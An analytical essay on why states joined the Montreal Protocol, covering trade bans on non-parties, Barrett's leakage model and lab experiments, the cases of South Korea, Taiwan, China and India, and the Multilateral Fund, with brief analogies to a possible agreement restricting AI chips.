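Leakage can solve this problem. Suppose the outsider's factories would expand enough under open trade to undo the cuts of two members. Each member would then lose 2 from leakage but only 1 from a ban, so the members have good reason to impose the ban. If leakage would undo only half of one member's cut, each would lose 0.5 and do better to keep trading. The threat is credible when members would lose less from refusing an outsider's trade than from the leakage this prevents.

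Barrett thinks this is the main reason the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible. He finds it ironic that leakage, which weakens any country's attempt to act alone, also lets a group of countries deter free riding. The OECD study found very few cases in which producers had moved, but the threat's credibility depends on the parties' worry that they would.

Even when a ban benefits the members as a group, each member would like an exception for itself. A member that reopens trade with the outsider alone gets the full gain of 1 but suffers only part of the harm from the leakage it causes. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model no member can do this, because the members decide together and the treaty then binds them all. The incentive to seek an exception matters for chips, because a few supplier countries would lose most of the sales while every member benefited from the ban.

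Barrett argues that deterring members from cheating is easier than getting states to join, because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. If the other members can credibly punish that, they can also punish smaller breaches with smaller penalties, which cost them less to impose. He says the threat of trade restrictions worked on Russia, but this overstates its success, since Russia still missed its deadline for ending production.

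### Why a ban that works is never used

If the threatened ban is credible and large enough, every state joins, so the ban is never applied. Once all ten states in the example have joined, each has the same trade as before the treaty, worth 9.

Barrett gives the example of the tariffs that the United States put on steel imports in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules, which allowed the European Union to respond with tariffs of its own. The EU chose politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start, so the EU never imposed them.

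The Montreal Protocol's bans on trade in the chemicals themselves did take effect, which is why Colombia needed an exemption, though they applied to fewer and fewer countries. Barrett writes that the protocol's trade restrictions were never imposed, which is true of the ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

It is therefore hard to tell whether a ban worked or was never needed, because in both cases every state is in the treaty and trade continues normally. The ozone treaty's success has other possible explanations. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that many policy experts think the treaty succeeded because DuPont wanted it to. The company's CFC patents had expired, and it hoped to make money from substitutes. The political scientist Jessica Green thinks the fossil fuel industry's influence has held back climate policy more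 than free riding between states has.

Stephen Andersen, who worked on the ozone treaty at the US Environmental Protection Agency, says instead that companies opposed the treaty until governments signed it, and were "flabbergasted" when governments did. Just before the signing, he hosted an event in Montreal on alternatives to CFCs, where company representatives disclosed almost nothing. Once the treaty was signed, they looked again and found more substitutes than they had expected.

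If Andersen is right, the cost of cutting fell partly because of the treaty. In the example, reducing the cost from 5 to 3 lowers the tipping point from seven other members to six. Cheaper substitutes and the trade ban would then have reinforced each other. But the model can't show how much each contributed, because it takes the cost as given.

### Laboratory games

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the theory on 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. In each round, every player handed in a red or a black card. Playing red meant contributing to a public good, which cost the player 5 tokens and gave everyone in the group 2. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. Trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens in some groups and 1 in others. By the formula above, a player gained by contributing only if at least three others contributed when trade was worth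 3 tokens, and only if all four did when it was worth 1.

For the first five rounds, players kept the full value of trade whichever card they played. Then they voted on whether to allow trade only between players who had handed in the same color card, red or black. They voted four times and played five rounds after each vote.

The experiment compared two rules for deciding whether to link trade. Under the unilateral rule, one vote linked trade for the whole group, and everyone could then play either card. The multilateral rule worked like a minimum participation clause. Linking needed three of five votes when trade was worth 3 and four of five when it was worth 1, and anyone who voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds. Each row of the table covers 20 groups.

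| Rule and value of trade | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Red cards played in linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, trade worth 3 | 80% | 80% | 85–94% |
| Multilateral, trade worth 3 | 50% | 95% | 98–100% |
| Unilateral, trade worth 1 | 100% | 75% | 58–72% |
| Multilateral, trade worth 1 | 40% | 75% | 97–100% |

In groups that chose not to link, players handed in red between 17% and 45% of the time. Under the unilateral rule with trade worth 1, every group linked straight away, but fewer than half coordinated. In 15 of the 18 cases of failure under the unilateral rule, groups either kept failing or gave up on linking. Groups with the multilateral rule were slower to start linking, but contributed almost fully once they did.

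Groups earned more on average under the multilateral rule when trade was worth 1. When trade was worth 3, average earnings did not differ significantly, because the faster start under the unilateral rule made up for its failures. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule in both cases. In a third arrangement, linking needed the same majority but nobody had to play red afterwards. This did no better than the unilateral rule, which suggests that the binding promise helped more than the vote.

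These results support the minimum participation clause, but they are limited evidence on whether a threat is credible, because the loss of trade was built into the payoffs and players couldn't choose to keep trading with someone who had stayed out. Players also had equal stakes, unlike states, and were playing for four euro cents a token. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), keeps the main theoretical warning that even in the best case, states that unilaterally link trade to a public good can't be sure of reaching the good outcome.

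### Barrett's doubts about climate

Barrett does not think promises alone can protect the climate. In another game he and Dannenberg designed, players pledged poker chips towards avoiding a catastrophe and reviewed each other's pledges, as governments do under the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to Inside Climate News, the reviews led players to pledge more but barely increased what they contributed.

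But he also doubts that broad trade sanctions would solve the problem. Producing almost anything emits greenhouse gases, so sanctions that prevented leakage would have to cover almost all goods and reflect how each was made. Even identical products from the same country can have very different emissions if, for example, their factories get electricity from different sources. The ozone parties faced this problem with circuit boards and could leave it unsolved without seriously weakening their treaty, but Barrett thinks the parties to a climate treaty could not.

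A blunter approach would be to ban or tax all trade with outsiders, without trying to measure emissions. This threat is hard to make credible, because a penalty severe enough to change the behaviour of a large economy usually hurts the countries that impose it too. Barrett also asks who would decide what each country owes and how to punish it. If outsiders thought the treaty unfair, they might retaliate and start a trade war.

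Sanctions would also have to cover members that broke their promises, or joining would become a way to avoid both the cuts and the penalties. The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was weak because countries had to impose it on themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part. Stronger penalties might not help, because governments that expect them may ask for weaker obligations.

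Barrett would instead split the problem into separate agreements for particular industries. Each would set the same standards for rich and poor countries, help poorer ones pay, and restrict trade with outsiders. He thinks aluminium is a good candidate because 12 countries make 82% of it, ten companies make more than half, and there are only two smelting technologies. Companies in such an industry already worry about competitors abroad, so the threat to shut out non-members is easier to believe. He would not use trade restrictions for electricity, which countries rarely sell to each other.

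By this standard, AI chips suit a trade ban better than greenhouse gases in general do. They are a single product, and their production is even more concentrated than that of aluminium. But Barrett's conditions for a legitimate ban also include common standards and help for poorer members, and a ban written by a few chip-making countries to suit themselves would not meet those conditions.

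## South Korea and Taiwan: exporters that stood to lose their markets

Many commentators credit the trade restrictions with bringing countries into the Montreal Protocol, and the OECD study considers South Korea perhaps the most important example. Korea had good reasons to stay out. Its own factories supplied 36% of the controlled substances it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Adapting to the treaty also looked likely to cost much more than the Multilateral Fund would pay. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989 (O'Connor 1991, *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol*), and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were both in the treaty. Korea joined on 27 February 1992 (UNEP record of ratifications).

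Brack (1996), a book on the treaty's trade provisions, concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members. The OECD study relies partly on Brack for its account of Korea, so the two are not independent evidence. The Korean Trade Promotion Agency wrote the chapter on Korea in Jha and Hoffmann's *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of case studies for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The agency is less sure than the OECD that trade was decisive, even though an export promoter might be expected to stress exports. Its evidence is trade figures and a survey of firms after Korea had joined, not what ministers or companies said when they were deciding, so its account of their motives is largely inference.

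### What Korea could make for itself

The agency reprints figures from Korea's chemical industry association that show Korea to be less self-sufficient than the OECD's figures do. The table gives tonnes made in Korea, then tonnes imported, and leaves out halons.

| | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 (coolant) | 5,143 / 599 | 4,771 / 384 | 5,862 / 2,518 | 4,203 / 8 |
| CFC-11 (foam) | 3,106 / 10,327 | 2,075 / 3,313 | 6,350 / 7,014 | 4,633 / 85 |
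| Other | 0 / 6,520 | 0 / 5,660 | 0 / 6,043 | 0 / 1,606 |
| Share made in Korea | 32% | 42% | 44% | 84% |

Korea made a larger share of its own supply in 1990 only because imports almost halved. Its output fell by about a sixth that year, then nearly doubled in 1991. By 1994 it made most of what it used, but by then it had joined the Protocol and used far less.

Which chemicals Korea imported matters more than the total. Korea made nearly all of its own CFC-12, which it began producing in 1977 with technology from KIST, a government research institute. But it recorded no output of any CFC besides CFC-11 and CFC-12, so the CFC-113 that its electronics firms used to clean parts was presumably among the 5,660 tonnes of other chemicals it imported in 1990. Outside the treaty, Korea could have kept its refrigerators running, but electronics, its largest export industry, would have needed CFC-113,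 which parties to the London Amendment had to stop selling to non-parties from 1 January 1993.

Korea might have built a CFC-113 plant. It imported all its halons until 1990 but made almost all of them itself by 1994. The agency suggests this was partly because foreign supplies had become uncertain.

### How Korea came to join

Korean industrial policy was to develop a technology at home and then replace imports with local production, and it succeeded with CFCs. Companies worried about what the treaty would cost them. The agency thinks this worry and Korea's ability to make its own CFCs may have delayed accession.

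The treaty reached South Korea's policy agenda in 1990. That December, KIST and private companies began a state-backed project to develop substitutes. In April 1991, ten months before joining the treaty, South Korea passed a law that required producers of controlled substances to get a licence and importers to get approval. Money from a charge on the chemicals went into a domestic fund for alternatives.

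The companies had reason to worry. One leading refrigerator maker spent more than $130 million over three years on a plant for CFC-free models, whose materials cost about 30% more. Larger firms tended to estimate their cost increase at 20% or less, but most smaller firms estimated it higher, and some were inclined to close or move into products the treaty did not cover. By August 1996, the domestic fund had provided only $21.6 million, for 76 projects.

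Korea's timing fits the trade deadlines closely. It joined three months before the treaty's list of products containing CFCs took effect. If it had stayed out, parties would have had to ban imports of its CFC refrigerators and air conditioners from May 1993. It ratified the London Amendment on 10 December 1992, three weeks before that amendment's export ban began.

The agency draws the opposite conclusion from the dates, arguing that a country so dependent on exports would have joined sooner if trade had been the only consideration. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the bans that could hurt Korea most did not start until 1993. Before then Korea could still sell its refrigerators and buy its solvent, so it lost little by waiting.

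### The threat to electronics

The agency estimates that the treaty's controls affected 42.4% of Korea's electronics exports. If the share was the same in 1989, that comes to about $5.7 billion. Korea's whole market for CFCs was worth about $50 million a year.

But circuit boards were at risk only from the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs. The parties were still considering that ban when Korea joined, and they decided against it in November 1993. Even if they had approved it, they would have had to agree on a list of goods and allow a further year before the ban began.

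That threat had existed since September 1987, and Korea stayed out for more than four years, so it was not enough by itself. It may still have contributed to the decision to join. A company planning an electronics factory in 1991 had to consider where it could sell in 1996, which the treaty left uncertain.

Thailand, another of the cases in Jha and Hoffmann, also had growing electronics exports, and it joined in 1989. It made no CFCs, so staying out would have cut it off from its main suppliers. The comparison suggests that needing to import the chemicals led countries to join faster than fear for their electronics exports did. But it covers only two countries, and Thailand had easier terms because it used little enough of the chemicals per person to qualify for the ten-year delay.

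### Korea's other reasons to join

The OECD study lists six other reasons a country might have had for joining and warns that nobody can say how much each one mattered.

Financial aid explains the least in Korea's case. The agency says that Korea used 0.62 kilograms of controlled substances per person in 1992, about twice the limit for Article 5 countries, so it joined without the ten-year delay and had to pay into the Multilateral Fund. But according to the OECD study, Korea joined as a developing country and lost that status later. If so, Korean officials may have hoped for some money in 1992. According to both, Korea regained Article 5 status in 1994, after cutting its use below the limit, and accepted a resolution that countries in its position should not draw on the Fund. The agency adds that the money available would not have come close to covering Korea's costs anyway.

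The ten-year delay that came with Article 5 status was worth more. Under the 1991 law, officials limited production and consumption to keep use below 0.3 kilograms per person, which suggests that the government wanted the status and was willing to cut use to get it. Use of CFCs and halons fell from 28,740 tonnes in 1991 to 10,946 in 1994. Korea had to make early cuts to qualify for the delay. The delay gave firms time to prepare, and only 26.3% of those surveyed had begun their phase-out in 1996. It was much less useful to exporters, whose foreign customers wanted CFC-free goods sooner.

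The agency thinks the prospect of getting technology for substitutes may have been a significant inducement to join, because Korea wanted to make them at home. But foreign companies held most of the patents, which would expire only after Korea's deadline, and asked for royalties so high that Korean firms saw them as a refusal to license. One refrigerator maker spent $16 million over three years developing a compressor, then needed another year to get around a Japanese patent. These problems arose after Korea joined, so they aren't evidence that it expected little technology in 1992.

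Public concern about ozone had risen sharply in many countries, but neither study offers evidence that it moved the Korean government.

The OECD study also cites as a factor the accounting rule that discouraged exports to non-parties. Korea bought thousands of tonnes of controlled substances a year from abroad, so its suppliers would have had a reason to press it to join. But the rule is itself a trade measure, so any effect it had strengthens the case for trade pressure.

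The most serious rival explanation is that multinational companies had signaled that CFCs had no future. Refrigerator makers in Korea concentrated their CFC-free production on exports because buyers in rich countries had stopped wanting the old models, and eight of the 26 exporters in the agency's survey had had trouble selling goods that relied on the controlled chemicals. Korean firms would have felt this pressure whether or not their government joined the protocol, so it explains the firms' conversion better than Korea's decision to join. Still, once exporters had to convert for their customers, joining cost the country less, so the market shift made the trade ban more effective.

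On this evidence, Korea probably joined mainly because of trade, and the parts of the ban that influenced it most were those with set dates, namely the end of CFC sales to non-parties and the closing of markets to CFC appliances.

Korea later broke the non-party ban. It exported 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a state that had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. Korea reported these small sales itself, and according to UNEP, the parties noted the breach, accepted Korea's commitment to stop and took no further action.

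### Taiwan: a government that could not join

Taiwan, another electronics exporter, could not become a party on any terms, because China regards it as part of its own territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The Taipei Times (2009) quotes a Taiwanese official named Yang as saying that Taiwan could not sign "because of political considerations" but had followed the Protocol's rules since 1989.

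Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party to this Protocol", so governments that did not regard Taiwan as a state had to decide whether it was a non-party. They disagreed, as a British letter of February 1993 shows (Foreign & Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). The US State Department had concluded in 1992 that the ban did not apply to Taiwan, and Britain had already advised Hong Kong, then its colony, that the treaty allowed it to trade CFCs with Taiwan. The European Commission thought the ban did apply. The European regulation implementing the treaty referred to "non-Parties" without the word "State", and on that wording Taiwan was plainly a non-party.

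Britain had commercial reasons for its view. Hong Kong traded in CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production facilities there. The Foreign Office accepted that its reading would weaken its leverage over Taiwan. It could tell the Taiwanese privately that the reading depended on good behaviour, but it could not say so in public, and the condition would have been hard to enforce. Jill Barrett, a legal adviser at the department, called the reading legitimate but "rather literal" in *Montreal Protocol* (1993), and thought it did not fully accord with the treaty's environmental aims.

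Diplomats had looked for a better solution at the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. One idea was for the parties to adopt a decision under their general power to take any further action the treaty's purposes required. The other was an informal understanding, outside the meeting, about what Article 4 meant. Either would have applied the rules to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. Then Taiwan raised the matter in a public statement, and the Foreign Office concluded that China would no longer agree. In theory the parties could have outvoted China with a two-thirds majority, but British officials doubted that anyone would risk China leaving the treaty over it.

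Britain instead sought to change the wording of the European regulation. According to a letter of January 1993, *Montreal Protocol* (1993), British environment department officials tried at least a dozen times to reach the Commission to find out what it was doing. In June, nearly six months after the export ban began, the Foreign & Commonwealth Office was still pointing out inconsistencies in the Commission's draft.

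### Whether the exemption helped Taiwan

The exemption for non-parties that obey the treaty's limits suited Taiwan's situation, but ECOLEX's *Decision IV/17C* (1992) shows that the parties addressed their offer of relief to "any State not party". To use it, Taiwan would have had to apply as a state, and the parties, including China, would have had to treat it as one. It is not clear that Taiwan ever received the exemption. Taiwan could trade without it with countries that accepted the American reading, but needed it where the Commission's reading held.

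Taiwan complied anyway. In 1993 it issued a regulation to control the chemicals on the Protocol's lists. A later version, reproduced in the Taiwanese Environmental Protection Administration's *Environmental Law Basics*, calculates consumption as the treaty does, as production plus imports minus exports. In 2004 Taiwan began cutting its use of HCFCs, to 65% of the 1989 level, according to the Taipei Times. *Draft Amendments to the Regulations on HCFC Consumption*, an official note, describes a further proposed change that lowers the limit to 0.5% of the baseline from 2020, to match the Protocol's schedule for developed countries. The draft also adopts the treaty's exceptions for cleaning rocket engines and for a medicine that treats burns. In 2025 Taiwan issued rules on HFCs in response to the Kigali Amendment, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025).

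It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban explains. Yang's claim that Taiwan had complied since 1989 came twenty years later, from a government that wanted credit for its record. If it is right, Taiwan started before any of the bans took effect. Uncertainty about whether the ban would apply to Taiwan may have been enough to worry its exporters, since the European Commission considered them subject to it, whatever Washington thought. Taiwan also had a diplomatic motive, because most governments do not recognise it and following a treaty it cannot sign is a way to be seen acting like a state. *Report on the 25th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Hsieh, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes how environment and foreign ministry officials went to the 2013 meeting in Bangkok partly to publicise Taiwan's compliance.

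The drawback for Taiwan is that others make the rules. In *Report on Attending the 36th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, Lu (2025), a Taiwanese official who attended the 2024 meeting, identifies decisions that Taiwan should keep following.

Both readings of Article 4 would have worked badly if Taiwan had been less cooperative. On the Commission's reading, the ban was close to a control that named Taiwan, because Taiwan could not lift it by joining. On the American reading, Taiwan could have kept making and trading CFCs under no obligation, which is the leakage the ban was meant to stop. The problem did not arise because Taiwan chose to comply.

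Trade law offers a way around the question of statehood. The World Trade Organization admits both states and customs territories that run their own trade policy, and Taiwan is a member under the name Chinese Taipei. In 2020 Taiwan notified the WTO of its import ban on the controlled chemicals. The record of that notice, WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020), cites the GATT exception for protecting life and health and leaves blank the space for commitments under other treaties. If Article 4 and its exemption had referred to customs territories, the parties could have judged Taiwan on its CFC figures without ruling on whether it was a state. The best time to add this wording was 1987, before China joined. By 1992 the change needed the consent of China, the member most opposed to it. A chip agreement with China as a founder would face the same objection about Taiwan, where TSMC has most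 of its factories, from the first day of negotiations.

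## China and India: the Multilateral Fund and the terms on which they joined

China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991, eight months before South Korea, and India joined on 19 June 1992. Neither depended on exports the way South Korea did. Both joined only after the other parties had promised to help with the cost.

### Why the ban was not enough

Most developing countries had played little part in negotiating the 1987 treaty, and many disliked the result. They had more than 75% of the world's people but used less than 16% of the ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*. They saw the treaty as making them pay for damage that richer countries had done, just as their own citizens were starting to afford refrigerators. It promised financial and technical help but set up nothing to deliver it. China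 and India expressed strong reservations, according to Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, and Malaysia called the treaty "inequitable" and likened it to "a trade war by environmental decree".

The ten-year delay for Article 5 countries was meant to make joining easier. During the delay, their limit was 0.3 kilograms per person a year. For China, with more than 1.1 billion people, that came to about 340,000 tonnes a year, nearly as much as the United States used in 1986. China used 46,600 tonnes that year, so it could have increased its use sevenfold without breaking the treaty.

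This was a generous concession, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. According to the OECD study, the delay and the trade ban together were clearly not enough. The delay postponed the cost of giving up CFCs without reducing it. A country that acquired many CFC refrigerators during those ten years might even have faced a higher cost at the end.

The parties needed China and India to join because the two countries together had nearly 40% of the world's population. Gallagher cites a calculation that if China's use of CFC aerosols rose by one can per person per year, the extra emissions would equal the whole cut that the United States had to make under the 1987 treaty. A study by the consultants Touche Ross projected that, without restraints, India's use would double between 1990 and 1996 and reach four and a half times its 1990 level by 2010.

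The ban put little pressure on countries as large as China and India. Both made their own CFCs for large home markets, and as long as both stayed out, they could legally trade with each other. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, but parties did not have to close their markets to non-parties' refrigerators until 1993, so the ban can't have caused the fall directly. Foreign buyers were probably already turning away from CFC models, since Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad over the same period. Chinese refrigerator makers needed new equipment more than they needed a treaty, so an offer of money and technology was more persuasive than a threat to trade.

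### The London bargain

In June 1990, delegates from sixty countries met in London to strengthen the treaty. Scientists had found that the cuts agreed in 1987 would not stop ozone loss, and the parties now wanted to phase out CFCs completely. That made joining more expensive for developing countries. China and India said they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

The United States at first strongly opposed a fund. According to Gallagher, it seems to have worried less about the amount than about the precedent, because developing countries might then expect similar funding for environmental problems that would cost far more to solve. At a preparatory meeting in May, American delegates argued that any money should come from the World Bank's existing resources, so that donors would give nothing extra. Other industrial countries accepted the idea of a fund, but Britain proposed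 limiting it to needs that ordinary aid did not cover.

Nobody knew how much money was needed. The Touche Ross study estimated India's costs at $1 billion between 1990 and 2010. Another study estimated that a global fund would need $240–300 million for its first three years. The head of UNEP estimated that all developing countries together would need $2 billion to $10 billion or more over 10 to 18 years. Donors wanted more studies before they committed themselves, and many developing countries suspected them of stalling.

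The two sides also disagreed about who should control the money. Donors wanted the World Bank to play a large part. Several developing countries wanted UNEP to run the fund alone, since votes at the Bank depend on how much money a country has put in. China was not yet a party, but it co-sponsored one of the main proposals, along with Finland, the Netherlands and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries.

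The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, at first for three years. Industrial countries would pay according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own costs, and the money had to be additional to their other aid. A donor could provide up to a fifth of its share directly to a developing country. UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank would carry out the work under a committee with equal numbers of donor and recipient countries.

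The Multilateral Fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991–93, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China's accession in June 1991 released $40 million of the additional money.

Donors also tried to limit the precedent the Fund would set. The revised preamble describes the science of ozone loss as well established and the cost of dealing with it as predictable. Gallagher reads this as an attempt to keep developing countries from claiming the same treatment over global warming, where neither was true. According to the OECD study, written seven years later, the Fund set a precedent anyway.

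India also wanted the technology to manufacture CFC substitutes itself, but Western governments said they could not promise technology that belonged to private companies. The compromise was a clause acknowledging that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on the money and technology reaching them. A country that could not comply because these had not arrived could report the problem, and the treaty's non-compliance procedure would not apply while the parties considered its case. India took this to mean that it could go on making CFCs if the technology did not arrive.

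### Whether the money or the ban brought states in

The OECD study concludes that the Fund was critical in bringing in China and India, and that once they were members, the trade restrictions made joining the best choice for practically every other country. In Barrett's model, payments lower the tipping point, and here they brought in the two states whose absence would have weakened the ban most. Had both stayed out, other non-parties could have traded with two enormous markets, but once they joined, non-parties had very little of the world economy left to trade with.

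Participation rose quickly after the London meeting, which supports this account. China and India also said they wanted money, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that hopes for money has a reason to say it won't join without it.

The amounts suggest that money was not India's only reason for joining. Its $40 million share of the first budget was about $13 million a year, while the Touche Ross estimate of its costs averages $50 million a year. These figures overstate the gap, because India could expect more in later rounds and most of its costs lay years ahead. Still, a gap would fit Barrett's argument that a trade ban reduces the payment needed to persuade a reluctant state to join, even if the ban isn't enough by itself.

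Another reading is that joining required very little of the two countries for most of the 1990s, while giving them money, a vote and secure access to markets. Their first limit, a freeze, did not apply until 1999. According to the OECD study, China's use of CFCs and halons had almost doubled to 90,900 tonnes by 1994, and India's had nearly tripled to 7,000. On this view, the grace period deserves more credit than the OECD gives it. But the same grace period had been on offer since 1987 without bringing in either country, so it can only have worked in combination with the Fund.

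The claim that the ban brought in everyone else is harder to test. The Fund was open to every Article 5 country, and those that joined after 1990 were responding both to the money and to the shrinking market outside the Protocol. The best evidence that the ban drew countries in is South Korea, which accepted that it would not draw on the Fund, but it depended unusually heavily on exports.

### What counts as an agreed incremental cost

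The treaty calls the extra costs that the Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", and in London the parties adopted a list of those that qualify. For a refrigerator factory, the list includes new equipment for handling a different coolant, patents and royalties, staff training and, for a limited period, the higher price of materials. The Fund subtracts any savings from the switch. If the factory would have replaced a machine anyway, the Fund covers only the part of the price that is due to the switch.

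In March 1999 the Fund's Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over about ten years to shut down all its CFC production. Because the factories were closing rather than converting, the relevant item on the list of eligible costs was the early retirement of plant, meaning what the owners lost by closing it before it wore out. Estimates of that loss depend on future prices and profits, which nobody can observe, so the final figure was negotiated. The Committee released the money in yearly instalments, after independent checks that production had fallen to the agreed level.

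China produced about 45,000 tonnes in the first year of the deal, so the Fund paid a little over $3 for each kilogram of annual production closed. According to the OECD study, the World Bank's projects for the Fund in 1997 cost about $5 per kilogram of annual use eliminated, and projects run by the two UN agencies that handled investment projects cost between $7 and $8. Closing CFC production appears to have cost less per kilogram than eliminating use, but China needed to do both because its refrigerator and foam makers also had to convert.

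The OECD study reports that some countries rapidly acquired capacity to produce the chemicals in order to qualify for more compensation. The Committee decided in 1995 not to pay for converting capacity installed after July of that year. A compute agreement that paid members to give up chips or data centres would also need a cut-off date, ideally set before the negotiations became public.

Gallagher criticises a different rule, under which the Fund helps pay for bulk imports of substitute chemicals but not for imports of finished products that cost more because they no longer use CFCs. A country that makes refrigerators can get help with the change, while one that buys them abroad pays the higher price itself. She thought this would weaken the treaty's efforts to discourage new factories.

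### Who controls the Fund

The Executive Committee has fourteen members, seven from Article 5 countries and seven from the rest, and the chair alternates between the two groups. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, according to the OECD study, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of each group, or five of its seven members. When all the parties vote on the Fund, according to Gallagher, they use the rule for adjustments, which requires two-thirds of all votes and a majority of each group. On a committee of fourteen, that would mean ten votes, with at least four from each group. Under either rule, the recipients or the donors can block a decision by voting together.

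Duval notes that no financial institution had given aid recipients such a veto before. The World Bank and the main development lenders weight votes in favour of the countries that put in the most money.

The London meeting changed voting in the treaty as a whole in the same direction. Under the 1987 text, tightening the limits on chemicals required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the total consumption of controlled substances. This let the largest users, which were then the industrial countries, block any change. The 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. China's influence therefore no longer depended on how many CFCs it used. A compute agreement that weighted votes by chips owned would repeat the 1987 rule and favour the United States for as long as it had the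 most chips.

At its first meeting, in September 1990, the Committee excluded non-governmental organisations, although they had attended the ozone negotiations. In December it said that it might invite some of them case by case. Gallagher found this unsatisfactory, because the Committee's choices would largely determine which technologies developing countries adopted.

### Late payments and threats to leave

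The donors were slow to pay. By October 1994 the Fund had received $216 million of the $393 million that governments had pledged since 1991, according to Duval, and it had spent only $25 million. Officials blamed the slow spending on late contributions and administrative problems with projects. India threatened to leave the treaty unless the industrial countries honoured their commitments.

China also applied pressure in 1996, when its environment agency said that replacing CFCs in refrigerator production would cost $260 million and that China could not meet its obligations without more money and technology. Meanwhile, its planners were aiming for a 30% increase in the number of refrigerators that used CFCs. But according to the OECD study, the success of exporters that had given up CFCs helped persuade China in the same period to bring its target for a complete phase-out forward from 2010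 to 2005.

The dispute was partly about law. The United States maintained that contributions to the Fund were not a legal obligation. Duval argues that the London Amendment made them one, and that a donor that failed to pay would be in breach of it. If the American view is right, China and India had accepted binding limits in return for money that donors could withhold. That would help explain their threats, since they had few other ways to hold donors to the deal.

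### How equal China's terms were

The treaty China joined did not mention it by name. The rules for Article 5 countries applied to any developing country with low use of controlled substances per head, and China qualified on the same test as Thailand or Kenya. It had one vote, like every other party, and belonged to a group that could block decisions about both funding and limits. Its commitments were binding and, like the other parties', led to the end of CFC production.

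China had better deadlines and payment terms than industrial countries. By 1994 it was using more than twice as much CFC and halon as the European Union, and the treaty still allowed it to increase its use. The Fund's rules do not require Article 5 countries to contribute, and China is still exempt, although it is now one of the world's largest economies.

China's position was weaker in one respect, because it had to accept a treaty whose basic design, including the ban on trade with non-parties, others had settled in 1987. It did influence the 1990 revision, but as an outsider whose consent the parties wanted. After it joined, it had a different kind of influence. In 1992, for example, British diplomats gave up on outvoting it over Taiwan.

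In AI, low use per head would not be a convincing reason to give China easier terms, because China would be one of the two main competitors. A fund would also have a different purpose. It could help poorer members get access to computing power, much as some proposals would share the benefits of AI with members, but the United States Congress seems unlikely to pay China to give up advanced chips.

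### What China has received, and the Fund today

China became the Fund's largest recipient. Besides the $150 million for closing China's CFC factories, the Committee approved about $54 million in 2001 to help the country's foam makers stop using CFC-11. In 2013 it agreed to pay up to $385 million by 2030 to close China's HCFC production. These three agreements alone total almost $590 million. India received $82 million under a 1999 agreement to close its CFC production.

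China stopped making CFCs in 2007, except small amounts for exempted uses. It finished two years later than its own earlier target but more than two years before the treaty's deadline. This is a strong result for the largest producer among the developing countries, and the instalments gave China a reason to keep to the timetable.

The Fund now pays mostly for replacing HCFCs and HFCs. The Committee meets twice a year. At one meeting in 2026, it approved $14 million for a single UN agency's 43 projects in 22 countries, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. One project will convert refrigeration in Morocco's fishing industry, from the boats to the freezing plants.

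In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million in funding for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier rounds, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report on the Kigali Amendment. The total is down from a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the three years, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations. The agreed total covers a little over half of the lower figure.

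The parties negotiate the budget afresh each round, so a smaller one breaks no promise, but it weakens the arrangement that brought China and India into the protocol. Under the London compromise, a developing country that misses a target can point to inadequate funding, and the panel's estimate would support its case.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious test of China's membership came in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make plastic foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Its concentration at remote monitoring stations fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast.

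Old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks should shrink over time. Montzka's team also found that a change in the movement of air between layers of the atmosphere might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

Two other signs pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, as it would if more gas were entering the air in the north. And at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants. In the team's simplest model, emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Countries were reporting almost no production, so the most likely explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 in secret.

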